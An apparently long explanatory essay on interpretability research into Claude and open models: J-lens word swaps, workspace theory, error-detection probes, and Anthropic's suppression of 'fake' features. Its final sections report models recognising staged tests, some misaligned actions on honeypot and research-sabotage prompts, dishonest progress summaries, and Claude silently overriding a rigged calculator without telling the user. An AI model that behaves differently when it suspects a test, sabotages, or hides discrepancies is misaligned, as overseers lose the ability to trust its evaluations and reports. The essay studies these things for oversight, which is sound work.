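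Someone who sees "prompt" and "injection" in a readout and reports that Claude has recognised a prompt injection is in much the same position as the people who saw Washoe sign "water" and "bird" near a swan and thought she had named it. Summerfield and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that AI systems scheme, but they ask for control conditions, clearer theories and less unwarranted mentalistic language. Controls are easier for interpretability researchers than they were for ape researchers, who couldn't repeat Washoe's encounter with the swan without the water. Interpretability researchers can run a model on the same emails a thousand times and change one sentence.

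## Do these words take part in the model's reasoning?

Researchers can edit a model's activations as well as its emails. When Claude works out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, "spider" appears in the J-lens readout. If "spider" plays no part in the reasoning, replacing it with "ant" inside the model should not change the answer.

### Swapping one word for another

Gurnee and colleagues swap two words by exchanging how much of each an activation contains. They make the two words' J-lens vectors the columns of a matrix V, and compute the two amounts, c, from the activation h:

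`c = V⁺ h`

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which gives the two amounts whose weighted sum comes closest to h. The new activation is:

`h_new = h + α V (σ(c) − c)`

Here σ exchanges the two amounts, and α is the strength of the swap, normally 1. If h contains 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the new activation contains 1 unit of "spider" and 4 of "ant". Setting α to 2 overshoots, giving −2 units of "spider" and 7 of "ant". The part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors does not change.

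Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When the researchers made the swap at every token, it answered 6. They got similar results in very different tasks. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night,", the readout contained "fight" before Claude began the next line, which it wrote as "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme had also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so Claude was using the planned ending to choose the words that led up to it. The researchers also asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The readout contained the English word "big", and swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

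Gurnee and colleagues measured how often this works on 50 factual questions with one unspoken intermediate step, replacing the intermediate with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using logit lens or tuned lens directions succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

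Swapping the intermediate animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model represented the animal before the number. If swapping the animals worked only because the "spider" vector contains a little of "8", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

These swaps don't show that the J-space is special, because other parts of the activation might have the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a probe for each intermediate without using the lens. For China, they averaged the activations from prompts that imply China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediates. They split each probe into a J-space part, which typically had 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. On 90 prompts, swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as predicted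 in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers also held the concept's J-space amounts at their original values, that figure fell to 6%. So most of the remainder's effect must have come from later layers turning it back into J-space words.

### The same word in many tasks

An intermediate result is more useful if many parts of the model can access it. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced Claude's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. With the same replacement each time, Claude answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

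They repeated this with four kinds of argument (countries, months, animals and number words) and four questions about each kind. The swapped-in answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a double-strength swap. Luck can't explain even the lower figure, since the answer had to outrank every other token in the vocabulary. Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none of the 48 with number words. It worked in 34 of the 96 trials with months or animals, and most of those successes were with months.

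Most of the failures occurred when the original concept was already faint in the readout. With number words, the model may do its arithmetic outside the J-space, or it may represent small numbers along directions that the lens doesn't find. Other evidence suggests that numbers the lens can read do play a role. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths, and in separate experiments, changing the activations at those depths affected the calculation. Nanda gives extra weight to a version of this check that derived the number directions without the J-lens.

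A tester who tries to swap out a faint "fake" could have the same difficulty. If the swap has no effect, the model's behavior may not depend on whether the emails are staged, or the lens vector for "fake" may be a poor match for whatever the model uses to represent that.

### Words that are readable but idle

Claude needed "spider" to reach its answer, but it doesn't need every word in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave it eight passages that never named the language they were written in, and swapped that language's name for another across the tokens of each passage's question. With a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made Claude say the language was French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It also gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" and the franc as the currency before the euro.

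But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish. It also detected a French sentence that the researchers had slipped into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all of these tasks. Presumably, Claude can continue a Spanish text from the Spanish words themselves, which the swap doesn't change, without needing the name of the language.

Claude can also use information that never appears in the readout. To break a line of text in the right place, a model has to track the line's length. When Claude continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke the line at about the right column, but the readout contained no numbers, and a swap that turned any number in the forties into one in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the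 answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S, although Claude never wrote a number.

| Task | Word in the readout? | Does a swap change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of a passage | Yes | Yes |
| Name an author who wrote in that language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | No |
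| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of that length | Yes | Yes |
| Break a line at the right column | No | No |

A readable word may therefore have no effect on the task the model is doing. If "fake" appears while Claude reads some emails, Claude could be using it to decide how to respond, or the word might matter only if somebody asked whether the emails were fake. One successful intervention doesn't show whether the word matters in other tasks, because the same swap controlled the choice of author but had no effect on the continuation. The line-break result also means that Claude could behave differently in staged scenarios without any test-related word in its readout.

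### What fails when the words are gone

Besides swapping single concepts, Gurnee and colleagues tried removing most of what the lens can read. They deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any word among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the damage wouldn't come just from stopping Claude from saying what it was about to say. They ran this ablation at three strengths, and the stronger versions covered more layers.

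Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step factual questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, Claude's next-word predictions changed much less. The predictions that did change tended to depend on something Claude had to infer from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In these cases, Claude's continuations were still plausible but generic.

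The researchers then tested ablation on fourteen tasks. Even heavy ablation hardly affected how well the model answered multiple-choice exam questions, picked the odd one out, found an answer in a given passage, or judged sentiment and grammaticality. But Sonnet 4.5's scores fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on Caesar ciphers, analogies, summaries, trivia, two-step questions, translation and sonnets. Performance on maths word problems held up much better when Claude wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could write down the intermediate results.

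Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which needs the J-space, and automatic processing, which doesn't. The division isn't entirely clean, since exam questions and trivia both test factual recall but fall on opposite sides of it. The researchers also suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as whatever doesn't need the J-space, but then it would be true by definition that automatic processing doesn't need it. Testing the claim would require specifying in advance which tasks are automatic, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't yet do this for an arbitrary task.

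The tasks can also be divided by whether Claude has to come up with words that the prompt doesn't contain. It does in nearly all the fragile tasks, while in all the robust ones it chooses from options, extracts words from the prompt, or gives a verdict of one or two words. The ablation deletes directions that lead to words, and sparing the most likely next tokens may not protect an answer that Claude is preparing several tokens ahead. So some of the damage may be to finding words rather than to reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because written-out maths also requires Claude to produce a lot of text. The Spanish experiment is cleaner evidence for the original division, since it changes a single word and the wrong answers are the ones we would expect from the new word.

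### Is the result built into the lens?

The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so we would expect them to be related to what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the link to verbal report is partly built into the method, but argue that the link to reasoning isn't. The vector for "ant" is the direction that, averaged over ordinary text, makes the model more likely to say "ant". That definition doesn't require the vector to change an answer from 8 to 6, or require the "China" vector to produce Beijing for one question and Asia for another.

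This is a good reply, but it doesn't protect every result. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that the lens favours directions along which a small change grows from layer to layer, stays roughly constant across token positions and has a consistent effect across contexts. The paper compares them to the leading Lyapunov modes of a dynamical system, which are the directions in which small disturbances grow fastest. Multiplying a change by 1.1 at each of 40 layers would make it about 45 times as large, while multiplying it by 0.9 would shrink it to about 1.5% of its original size. Consistency matters because the lens averages over contexts, so opposite effects cancel out.

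The paper takes no position on whether these properties amount to a workspace, but argues that the lens's preferences explain the earlier empirical results. Those preferences do make some of the results less surprising. For example, Gurnee and colleagues report that in the middle layers, the components that process one position at a time amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions. We would expect a result like this from a method that selects directions whose effects grow. Butlin and colleagues also raise this worry in their commentary. Amplification can explain why a swap has a large effect, but not why the effect is the right one.

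Gurnee and colleagues also tested the link between speech and silent reasoning by training a model. They stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give reflections that drew on Anthropic's written principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after the transcript showed it inventing a software bug. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also made words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more common in the readout. Deleting the J-lens directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22, but the same deletion had no effect on the original model.

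In a second test, which gave the model a role with a hidden instruction to deceive, training cut the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but deleting such words brought it back only to 0.23. Nanda likes the technique but thinks it provides little evidence about the J-lens account in particular, since several theories of how language models work could have suggested it. That seems fair for the effect of the training. The deletion result is more specific, because most of the improvement in the first test depended on words that the model never had to say.

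### The comparison with a human workspace

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel and without awareness on tasks such as recognising faces or parsing sentences. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, from which it reaches all the processors at once. Dehaene, Naccache and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version in which neurons with long-range connections, especially in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, broadcast this information.

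Dehaene and Naccache hold that a conscious machine must make information globally available for flexible use and must monitor itself. They think Claude clearly meets the first requirement and shows preliminary signs of the second. They call the J-space a landmark in consciousness research, partly because it emerged in training without anyone designing it. This suggests to them that brains and language models may have arrived at the same way of reusing intermediate results. They also envy the swaps, because neuroscientists cannot replace one conscious thought with another in a person.

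Dehaene and Naccache also describe how the model differs from a human workspace. A human workspace holds perhaps three or four items, far fewer than the 25 or so J-lens vectors active at once, although many of those vectors belong to the same idea. The J-space has no dedicated units and shares the model's units with everything else it represents. The brain uses loops of activity to sustain a thought, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. Dehaene and Naccache allow that successive layers, and the model's ability to reread its own output, may partly substitute for such loops. Claude also lacks a body and a lasting memory of events, and its attention can reach all earlier tokens equally well, so its sense of time would be very unlike ours.

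Their commentary grew out of several rounds of discussion with Anthropic, and some of their objections led to new experiments. One concerned ignition, the sudden all-or-none jump in brain activity when a faint stimulus becomes conscious. Gurnee and colleagues looked for an equivalent by giving Claude blends of two country names in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched at a threshold. The activation outside the J-space did much the same slightly later, so the jump isn't limited to the words the lens can read.

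Another experiment was based on tests in which people must avoid an obvious response. Claude read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country described or a different one. After "France" was deleted from the earlier workspace layers, Claude could still name France when asked to, but was about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Deleting an unrelated country had a significantly smaller effect. Claude apparently needs "France" in those earlier layers to avoid saying the word, but not to say it.

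Dehaene and Naccache also proposed trace conditioning, which tests whether a subject can link two events across a gap in time. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested a version for Claude, in which "violin" at the start of a sequence means that "river" will come at the end. In preliminary results, removing J-space content made Claude's predictions worse when other words separated the pair, but not when the two words were adjacent. Dehaene and Naccache also want to know whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence and its detection of its own errors. The question about error detection bears directly on "ERROR", and answering it requires comparing the J-space content with the model's actual mistakes.

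### A set of words or a single stream?

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, in which the current contents influence what enters next and shared mechanisms carry the contents to the rest of the model. The strongest is that this stream works as global workspace theory describes, with a bottleneck between specialised modules and a broadcast to all of them.

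They consider the evidence for the weakest claim strong, and they see promising signs of a stream. The J-space seems to have limited room, and one step of a calculation leads to the next. A small group of attention heads also seems to specialise in carrying J-space content between tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the top 1% of these heads, 67% of the top 25 words remained in the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. Claude's predicted next token changed at just 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

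But Butlin and colleagues note that these averages could hide heads that each carry only a fragment of the J-space. Words useful for arithmetic and words useful for fiction might have separate mechanisms and little influence on each other. The limit on capacity is also uncertain, because the lens can't be used to count concepts outside its vocabulary. They suggest that the J-space may only approximate some truer workspace. That workspace might have a single representation for "dog", "Dog" and "chien", which are separate in the vocabulary, and different representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. On the strongest claim, nobody has found the separate modules that the theory requires, though Butlin and colleagues note that this picture may be idealised even for brains.

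If these words form a set rather than a stream, "fake" and "email" could both be available and influence different parts of the model without ever combining, but a thought that the emails are fake requires the two to interact.

Butlin and colleagues think the results make it modestly more likely that Claude feels something. Some philosophers hold that experience is just this kind of access to information, and even those who disagree may take unexpected similarities to human minds as some evidence. But workspace theory grew out of comparisons between conscious and unconscious states in people, so it may leave out conditions for experience that every human brain meets, such as being made of living cells or regulating a body. Butlin and colleagues add that access to information might matter morally even without experience.

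### Results on other models

Nanda argues that something like a working memory should exist. If a model calculates (3 + 4) × 2 without writing out the steps, it has to store the 7 somewhere, and everything that passes from one layer to the next goes through the residual stream. If many circuits produce and use the same concept, it also makes sense for them to share one direction for it. He suspected this before he read the paper, so he needed little convincing. The swap experiments, especially the couplet and the arithmetic, were among the evidence he found most persuasive. He was also struck by a task in which Claude had to repeat or change its last choice depending on whether the outcome had made it happy or sad. Swapping the words for the two strategies at the end of the prompt reversed its choice.

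Nanda's group got mixed results when it tried to repeat the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, although he summarised them as replicating the core claims. The group built the lens from only 25 prompts. The multilingual experiments worked for both reading and swapping, and so did an experiment on misspelt words. Telling the model what to think about had moderate success, and swapping the item it was about to name had a weak positive effect. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes by his team or to a weaker model.

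The most important result here is for two-step questions, where swapping the intermediate changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda had considered a simpler explanation, in which the model combines a general direction for Frenchness with one for "capital city" and gets Paris in a single step, rather than reasoning from champagne to France to Paris. He thinks the difference in depth between the two swaps rules this out for Claude. He has no such evidence for Qwen, and suspects that his questions were too easy. His replication is therefore stronger evidence that the lens finds meaningful directions in Qwen than that Qwen reasons through them.

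The same group found that Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, appeared in the readout when the model read something ambiguous, like a crossword clue or the first line of a poem. This finding isn't in Anthropic's paper. Steering against these tokens made Qwen miss jokes. When told that "a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it normally recognised the pun, but with the steering it praised the egg's nutritional value. However, deleting the tokens' directions had little effect, and Nanda cautions that steering can simply break a model.

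Other work on open models has mostly involved reading activations without intervening on them. *J-Space* applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a far smaller model than Claude, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, then "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25. The logit lens showed nothing about spiders until around layer 26. This confirms that the intermediate word can be read in a small model, but not that Gemma uses it. Yan and colleagues describe the lens as a causal map from activations to expected future output, but that link holds only on average, so showing that a word matters on a particular prompt still requires an intervention.

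Some of the best support from outside Anthropic predates the J-lens. In a study cited by Gurnee and colleagues, Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find the unspoken intermediate answer in two-step questions. They then changed the model's final answers by editing its activations along the directions they had found.

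## Do models act on their internal signs of error?

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to respond to mistakes in code. They wrote a short Python function to add two numbers, with the variable "right" misspelt as "rihgt". The feature, which came from their smallest dictionary, was active almost continuously from the misspelling onward.

That example alone would have fit the label "Python typo", so the researchers tested the feature on others. It was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. It was active on division by zero and on function calls with invalid input, where nothing is misspelt. The researchers concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of code errors, though probably not all of them.

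They then forced the feature to a high value in code without a bug, and Claude made up an error message. When they forced it to a large negative value in code with a bug, Claude predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug. When they suppressed the feature again after adding ">>>" to the end of the prompt, which Python's interactive mode displays when it is ready for a new line of code, Claude rewrote the code without the bug.

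### What the code-error feature stands for

The feature could mean that the code is faulty, that an error message is coming, or that somebody should correct the code. The invented error message fits either of the first two readings. So does the bug-free output, since a model that no longer predicts an error message will predict the next most likely text, which is the code's result.

The rewritten code is more informative. If the feature only predicted error messages, suppressing it should have made little difference after ">>>", where the text is code. If the feature meant "correct this", suppressing it should have made a correction less likely, but Claude produced one. The result makes most sense if the feature marks the code as faulty. Without that mark, Claude would write the function the usual way.

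This is also the least robust of the three results. Templeton and colleagues call it "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt. They present all three as single examples and don't report how often each effect occurs.

"This code will fail" may be a better label for the feature than "there is a bug here". Several of the passages that activate it most strongly contain code that somebody apparently wrote to fail on purpose, such as a function called "thisFunctionCrashes" and an attempt to load "notAValidPythonModule". The bugs in the researchers' own tests are also of kinds that normally stop a program, so they fit both labels. Templeton and colleagues don't report trying a bug that raises no error message, which would separate the two.

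Even so, this is decent evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet used the feature, because pushing it up or down changed what the model wrote in ways that fit the label. But the experiments were about what code prints and how it continues, so they don't show that the feature would lead Claude to warn a user about a bug.

### What the "ERROR" readout showed

The 2026 evidence is much more limited. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents J-lens readouts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six example prompts, and "ERROR" appears in the readout for one of them. Gurnee and colleagues don't compare that readout with one from a corrected version of the same code, or count how often "ERROR" appears over a larger set of bugs. They also don't swap or remove "ERROR" to see what changes, in the main text or the appendices.

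Reading a feature without intervening on it can show at most that the feature tracks errors, and a single prompt is weak evidence even for that. A direct test would be to remove the internal "ERROR" feature and ask Claude whether the code is correct.

The appendices contain one more example with a bug, in which the oracle lens finds "delete keys while iterating" in a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that at most tokens this lens produces phrases that look like predictions of the text to come, while at boundaries such as line breaks and full stops the phrases often read like comments on the situation. The phrases about the bug appeared at a boundary, the indentation before the return statement, which slightly favours reading them as an assessment.

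Another of their examples suggests how such an assessment might arise. At the words "for k" in some code, the lens gave ", v in list(d.items(" as a likely continuation. Programmers normally copy a dictionary's items into a list first so that they can safely delete keys while looping over them. If this example comes from the same buggy function, which the variable name "d" suggests but doesn't prove, Haiku had predicted the safe version before it reached the unsafe one. Part of what looks like noticing a bug might then be a mismatch between predicted and actual code. People often notice bugs that way too, but correct code in an unusual style would also produce a mismatch.

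In another experiment, words about error did appear alongside corrections. The researchers forced Sonnet 4.5 to begin its answer with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city. Words like "false" and "despite" were common in the readout right after the error, and in nearly every case the model corrected itself or ended its turn. It argued for the wrong statement only 3% of the time, a figure that also covers prompts about other people's obvious preferences. When the forced answer went against its own preferences, it rarely objected in its output. Nobody tested whether removing "false" would stop the corrections.

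### Confidence that can disagree with the answer

When researchers insert a wrong capital city into Claude's answer, Claude can easily catch the error because it would never have chosen that city. A model's own errors should be harder for it to detect, since it has to use the same knowledge that produced them. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), using a distinction from the neuroscience of decision-making.

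In a first-order account of confidence, the signal that selects an answer also determines how confident the system is in that answer. For a language model, that signal is the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives 40% to Sydney, 35% to Canberra and 25% to Melbourne. If it always picks the most likely option, it answers "Sydney" with a confidence of 40%.

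In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the answer once it is complete. If the answer is Sydney, this process might favour Canberra over Sydney by 70% to 20%. Similarly, people can recognise that a suggested name is wrong even when they can't recall the right one.

Kumaran and colleagues write that a first-order system has no basis for detecting its errors, because the answer it chose is by definition the one it rates highest. That is a little too strong, because the first-order signal gives Sydney only a 40% chance of being right. The system could sensibly reply "probably wrong", but it couldn't rank Canberra above Sydney.

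A signal that can disagree with the answer is better evidence of assessment than low confidence is, because a token can have a low probability for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, a model might divide its probability between "the US", "America" and "the United States" while being certain of the country. Disagreement requires a second computation that takes the finished answer as input and produces a result that counts against it. That result is much closer to "this answer is wrong" than to "many things could come next".

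### How often the model catches itself

The main experiment used Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and 7,227 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Gemma gave a short answer without any reasoning and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers then showed it the question and its own answer, and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Finally, they asked it for the correct answer. Gemma always chose its most likely token, so random sampling couldn't explain any improvement on the first answer.

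It answered 75.5% of the questions correctly at first. It then accepted 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues summarise this with a standard measure of sensitivity:

`d′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)`

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of 0 means the model says yes equally often for its right and wrong answers. The rounded shares give about 2.05 − 0.47 = 1.6, and the exact data give 1.67. Gemma was therefore fairly sensitive to its errors but strongly biased towards saying yes. When it said no, the "no" was correct roughly five times in six.

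Gemma also acted on its verdicts, changing 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, compared with 27% of those it had accepted. About a third of the changes led to a correct answer, and overall accuracy rose to 79.2%.

Gemma was much better at catching wrong answers from elsewhere than its own. In a second experiment with 1,929 of the questions, the prompt attributed every answer to an unnamed candidate. Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, 11% of implausible ones on the right topic, and 2% of unrelated ones. The label "your answer" can't explain the difference, because the prompt didn't use it. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because Gemma's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while it could answer most of the questions in the other groups.

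### The signal after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues looked for the assessment at the newline token directly after the answer. Activations at a token can't depend on later tokens, so those at the newline can reflect the question and the answer but not the request to verify, which comes later.

They trained linear probes on this activation to predict whether Gemma would accept or reject its answer. The table gives the results for layer 30 of 62, alongside scores for predictors based on Gemma's outputs. Each score is the chance that the predictor correctly orders a random pair of answers, one accepted and one rejected, so guessing would score 0.5.

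| Predictor of Gemma's verdict | All answers | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Best combination of measures without the probe | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the newline | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The right-hand column matters most. Among wrong answers, token probability barely predicts which errors Gemma will catch, which is strong evidence against even the more generous first-order account. The probe predicts the verdict almost perfectly before anyone asks Gemma for one. A control based on the words and lengths of the questions and answers scored only 0.56 over all answers, so wording alone doesn't explain the probe's performance.

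The researchers also accounted for how often the model answered each question correctly in 20 further attempts, and the probe still improved predictions of whether Gemma would change its answer. The signal therefore seems to reflect the particular answer as well as the difficulty of the question.

Kumaran and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the signal shows whether the model knows enough to fix its error. The main evidence for this is weak. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe scored 0.61 at predicting which changes would succeed, while the other measures did no better than chance. The probe's advantage is real, but someone using it would often be wrong.

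The error-detection results held up on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where the newline probe scored 0.92 on wrong answers. They also held up when Gemma judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, though Gemma was much worse at catching its errors there. A probe trained on that task scored 0.93 on trivia, but one trained on trivia scored only 0.59 on the sentence task. If there is a general "my answer is wrong" direction, the trivia probe didn't isolate it.

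### Does the signal affect the verdict?

To test whether Gemma uses its internal signs of error, the researchers first removed the information about the answer by replacing the input vectors of its tokens with averages from other questions. This lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09 on a set of 1,000 questions. Then they restored the original activation at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring the newline at layer 30 brought d′ back to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the last token of the answer worked at earlier layers, and restoring the last token of the whole prompt worked at later ones. Information seems to move from the answer, through the newline, to the end of the prompt, where Gemma gives its verdict.

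At two other positions, one and nine tokens after the newline, probes could still predict the verdict, but restoring the activations there had no effect. Those activations apparently contain copies of the information that Gemma doesn't use for this task. A researcher who had probed only those positions would have found an accurate "error" signal that didn't affect behaviour.

The newline isn't essential either. Replacing its activation with an average, while leaving the answer intact, had no detectable effect at any layer. Doing the same to the last token of the answer was very damaging, and at layer 27 replacing both lowered d′ to 0.31, compared with 0.82 for the answer token alone. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the two positions hold the signal redundantly. If so, seeing no change after removing a signal at one position doesn't show that the model wasn't using it.

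This argument has a gap, because the researchers restored the newline's whole activation, which may well contain both the answer and an assessment of it. Later layers could have recovered "Sydney" from the newline and computed a new verdict. The probe makes this less likely by showing that a verdict is already readable there, but the experiment doesn't rule it out. A more convincing test would change the activation only along the probe's direction and check whether Gemma starts rejecting answers it would have accepted.

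### When the signal is there and the answer is still wrong

Gemma accepted 68% of the errors, and for most of these the evidence suggests that it acted on a mistaken assessment rather than detecting the error and ignoring it. When it accepted a wrong answer, the internal signal had usually favoured acceptance too. The probe's score has a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer is correct, though some of that difference arises because the researchers trained the probe on verdicts. The mistaken assessments support calling the signal a representation, since comparing it with the answer key shows when it is wrong.

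Some of the errors Gemma accepted look like cases of unexpressed doubt. Gemma changed 27% of them when asked again, and the newline activation predicted which ones with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for Gemma's outputs. In these cases, the activations contained a sign of error even though Gemma had answered yes.

Other researchers report larger gaps between what a model's activations contain and what it outputs. Kumaran and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Orgad and colleagues, which found that a model can encode the correct answer yet consistently give a wrong one. They also cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, in which activations at the first output token predicted with about 75% accuracy whether an answer was correct. Such accuracy figures mean little without a baseline. On TriviaQA, for example, always guessing that Gemma was right would be 75.5% accurate.

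A probe can detect errors that the model doesn't know it is making, because the researcher trains the probe on an answer key that the model doesn't have. For example, if a model is usually wrong about 1970s pop music, a probe can learn to predict errors from the model's internal representation of the topic, even if the model has never connected that topic with being wrong. To show that the model knows it is likely to be wrong, researchers would have to show that it uses this information, for instance to express doubt or change its answer.

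Even a model that has worked out the right answer may be unable to use it for checking. In 2025, Bertolazzi and colleagues studied arithmetic in small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. According to Kumaran and colleagues' summary, these models check a sum with attention heads that only compare digits, and they do so before higher layers have finished the calculation. The correct result may appear a few layers too late to expose the error, so this failure doesn't require the model to be hiding anything.

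Two cases in Gurnee and colleagues' appendices show that recognising an error, acting on it and reporting it don't always happen together. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a geometry problem whose answer is 24. In its written reasoning it repeatedly derived 24 but kept writing 48, at one point with the words "The answer will be stated as 48. No! As 24!" This reasoning shows, without any probe, that Claude had recognised the error, but it still gave 48 as its final answer.

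In the other, testers rigged Claude's calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. It had evidently rejected the tool's result, but a user who saw only the reply wouldn't have known that the calculator was wrong.

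## Do models act on their internal signs that a situation is fake?

Researchers have intervened on features that read as "fake" far more than on those that read as "ERROR", because a model that recognises tests can undermine them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that, as training went on, the model said increasingly often that it was being tested. When models say this, they rarely do anything harmful in the test. Testers could discard those runs and judge the model by the others, but only if the model says so whenever it recognises a test. Anthropic therefore looked for signs of recognition inside the model and tried suppressing them.

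### Features that grew during training

Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of Claude from partway through post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into the Assistant. It then ran the same prompts through an early version and the final one, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had grown. The "fake or suspicious content" feature grew most on a set of 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. It also ranked first on a test of research sabotage, third on one about financial crimes and fifth on a set of blackmail scenarios. Features for "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and online discussions of AI safety also grew.

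Feature activity hardly changed on ordinary documents like those used in pretraining, so training hadn't simply made the "fake" feature more active everywhere. Anthropic measured activity on the honeypots before Claude had responded, so Claude's own remarks about tests can't explain the increase there. But a high ranking is only a reason to investigate a feature further, since the honeypot top ten also included features for word fragments and for colons in structured data.

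A person replaced the feature's automatic label with "fake or suspicious content". The feature is strongly active on false statements and made-up terms, and it promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". None of this is specific to testing. The feature would probably have grown whether Claude had become better at noticing staged scenarios or warier in general.

Anthropic also compared the scores that Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 gave to possible next tokens, and exaggerated the difference. If Sonnet 4 gave a token a score of 2 and Sonnet 4.5 gave it 3, the exaggerated version gave it 4. This version identified honeypots as tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its response. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 itself didn't mention a test, though it apparently had a tendency to do so that was too weak to show in the text.

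### Suppressing the features

For the main experiment, Anthropic collected 14 directions that might help Claude recognize tests. Ten were SAE features, including the four that had grown and others with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". Anthropic computed the other four from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activation for "The following is a real scenario" from the one for "The following is a fictional scenario". It then steered Claude away from one direction at a time, at every token.

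| Test | Spoken recognition, unaltered | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, directions suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the directions made Claude less likely to mention a test, but for several directions it had no effect on how often Claude misbehaved. Even when the direction with the largest effect was suppressed, Claude misbehaved less often than Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. In the financial crimes test, Claude rarely mentioned being tested even without suppression, and suppression never made it misbehave.

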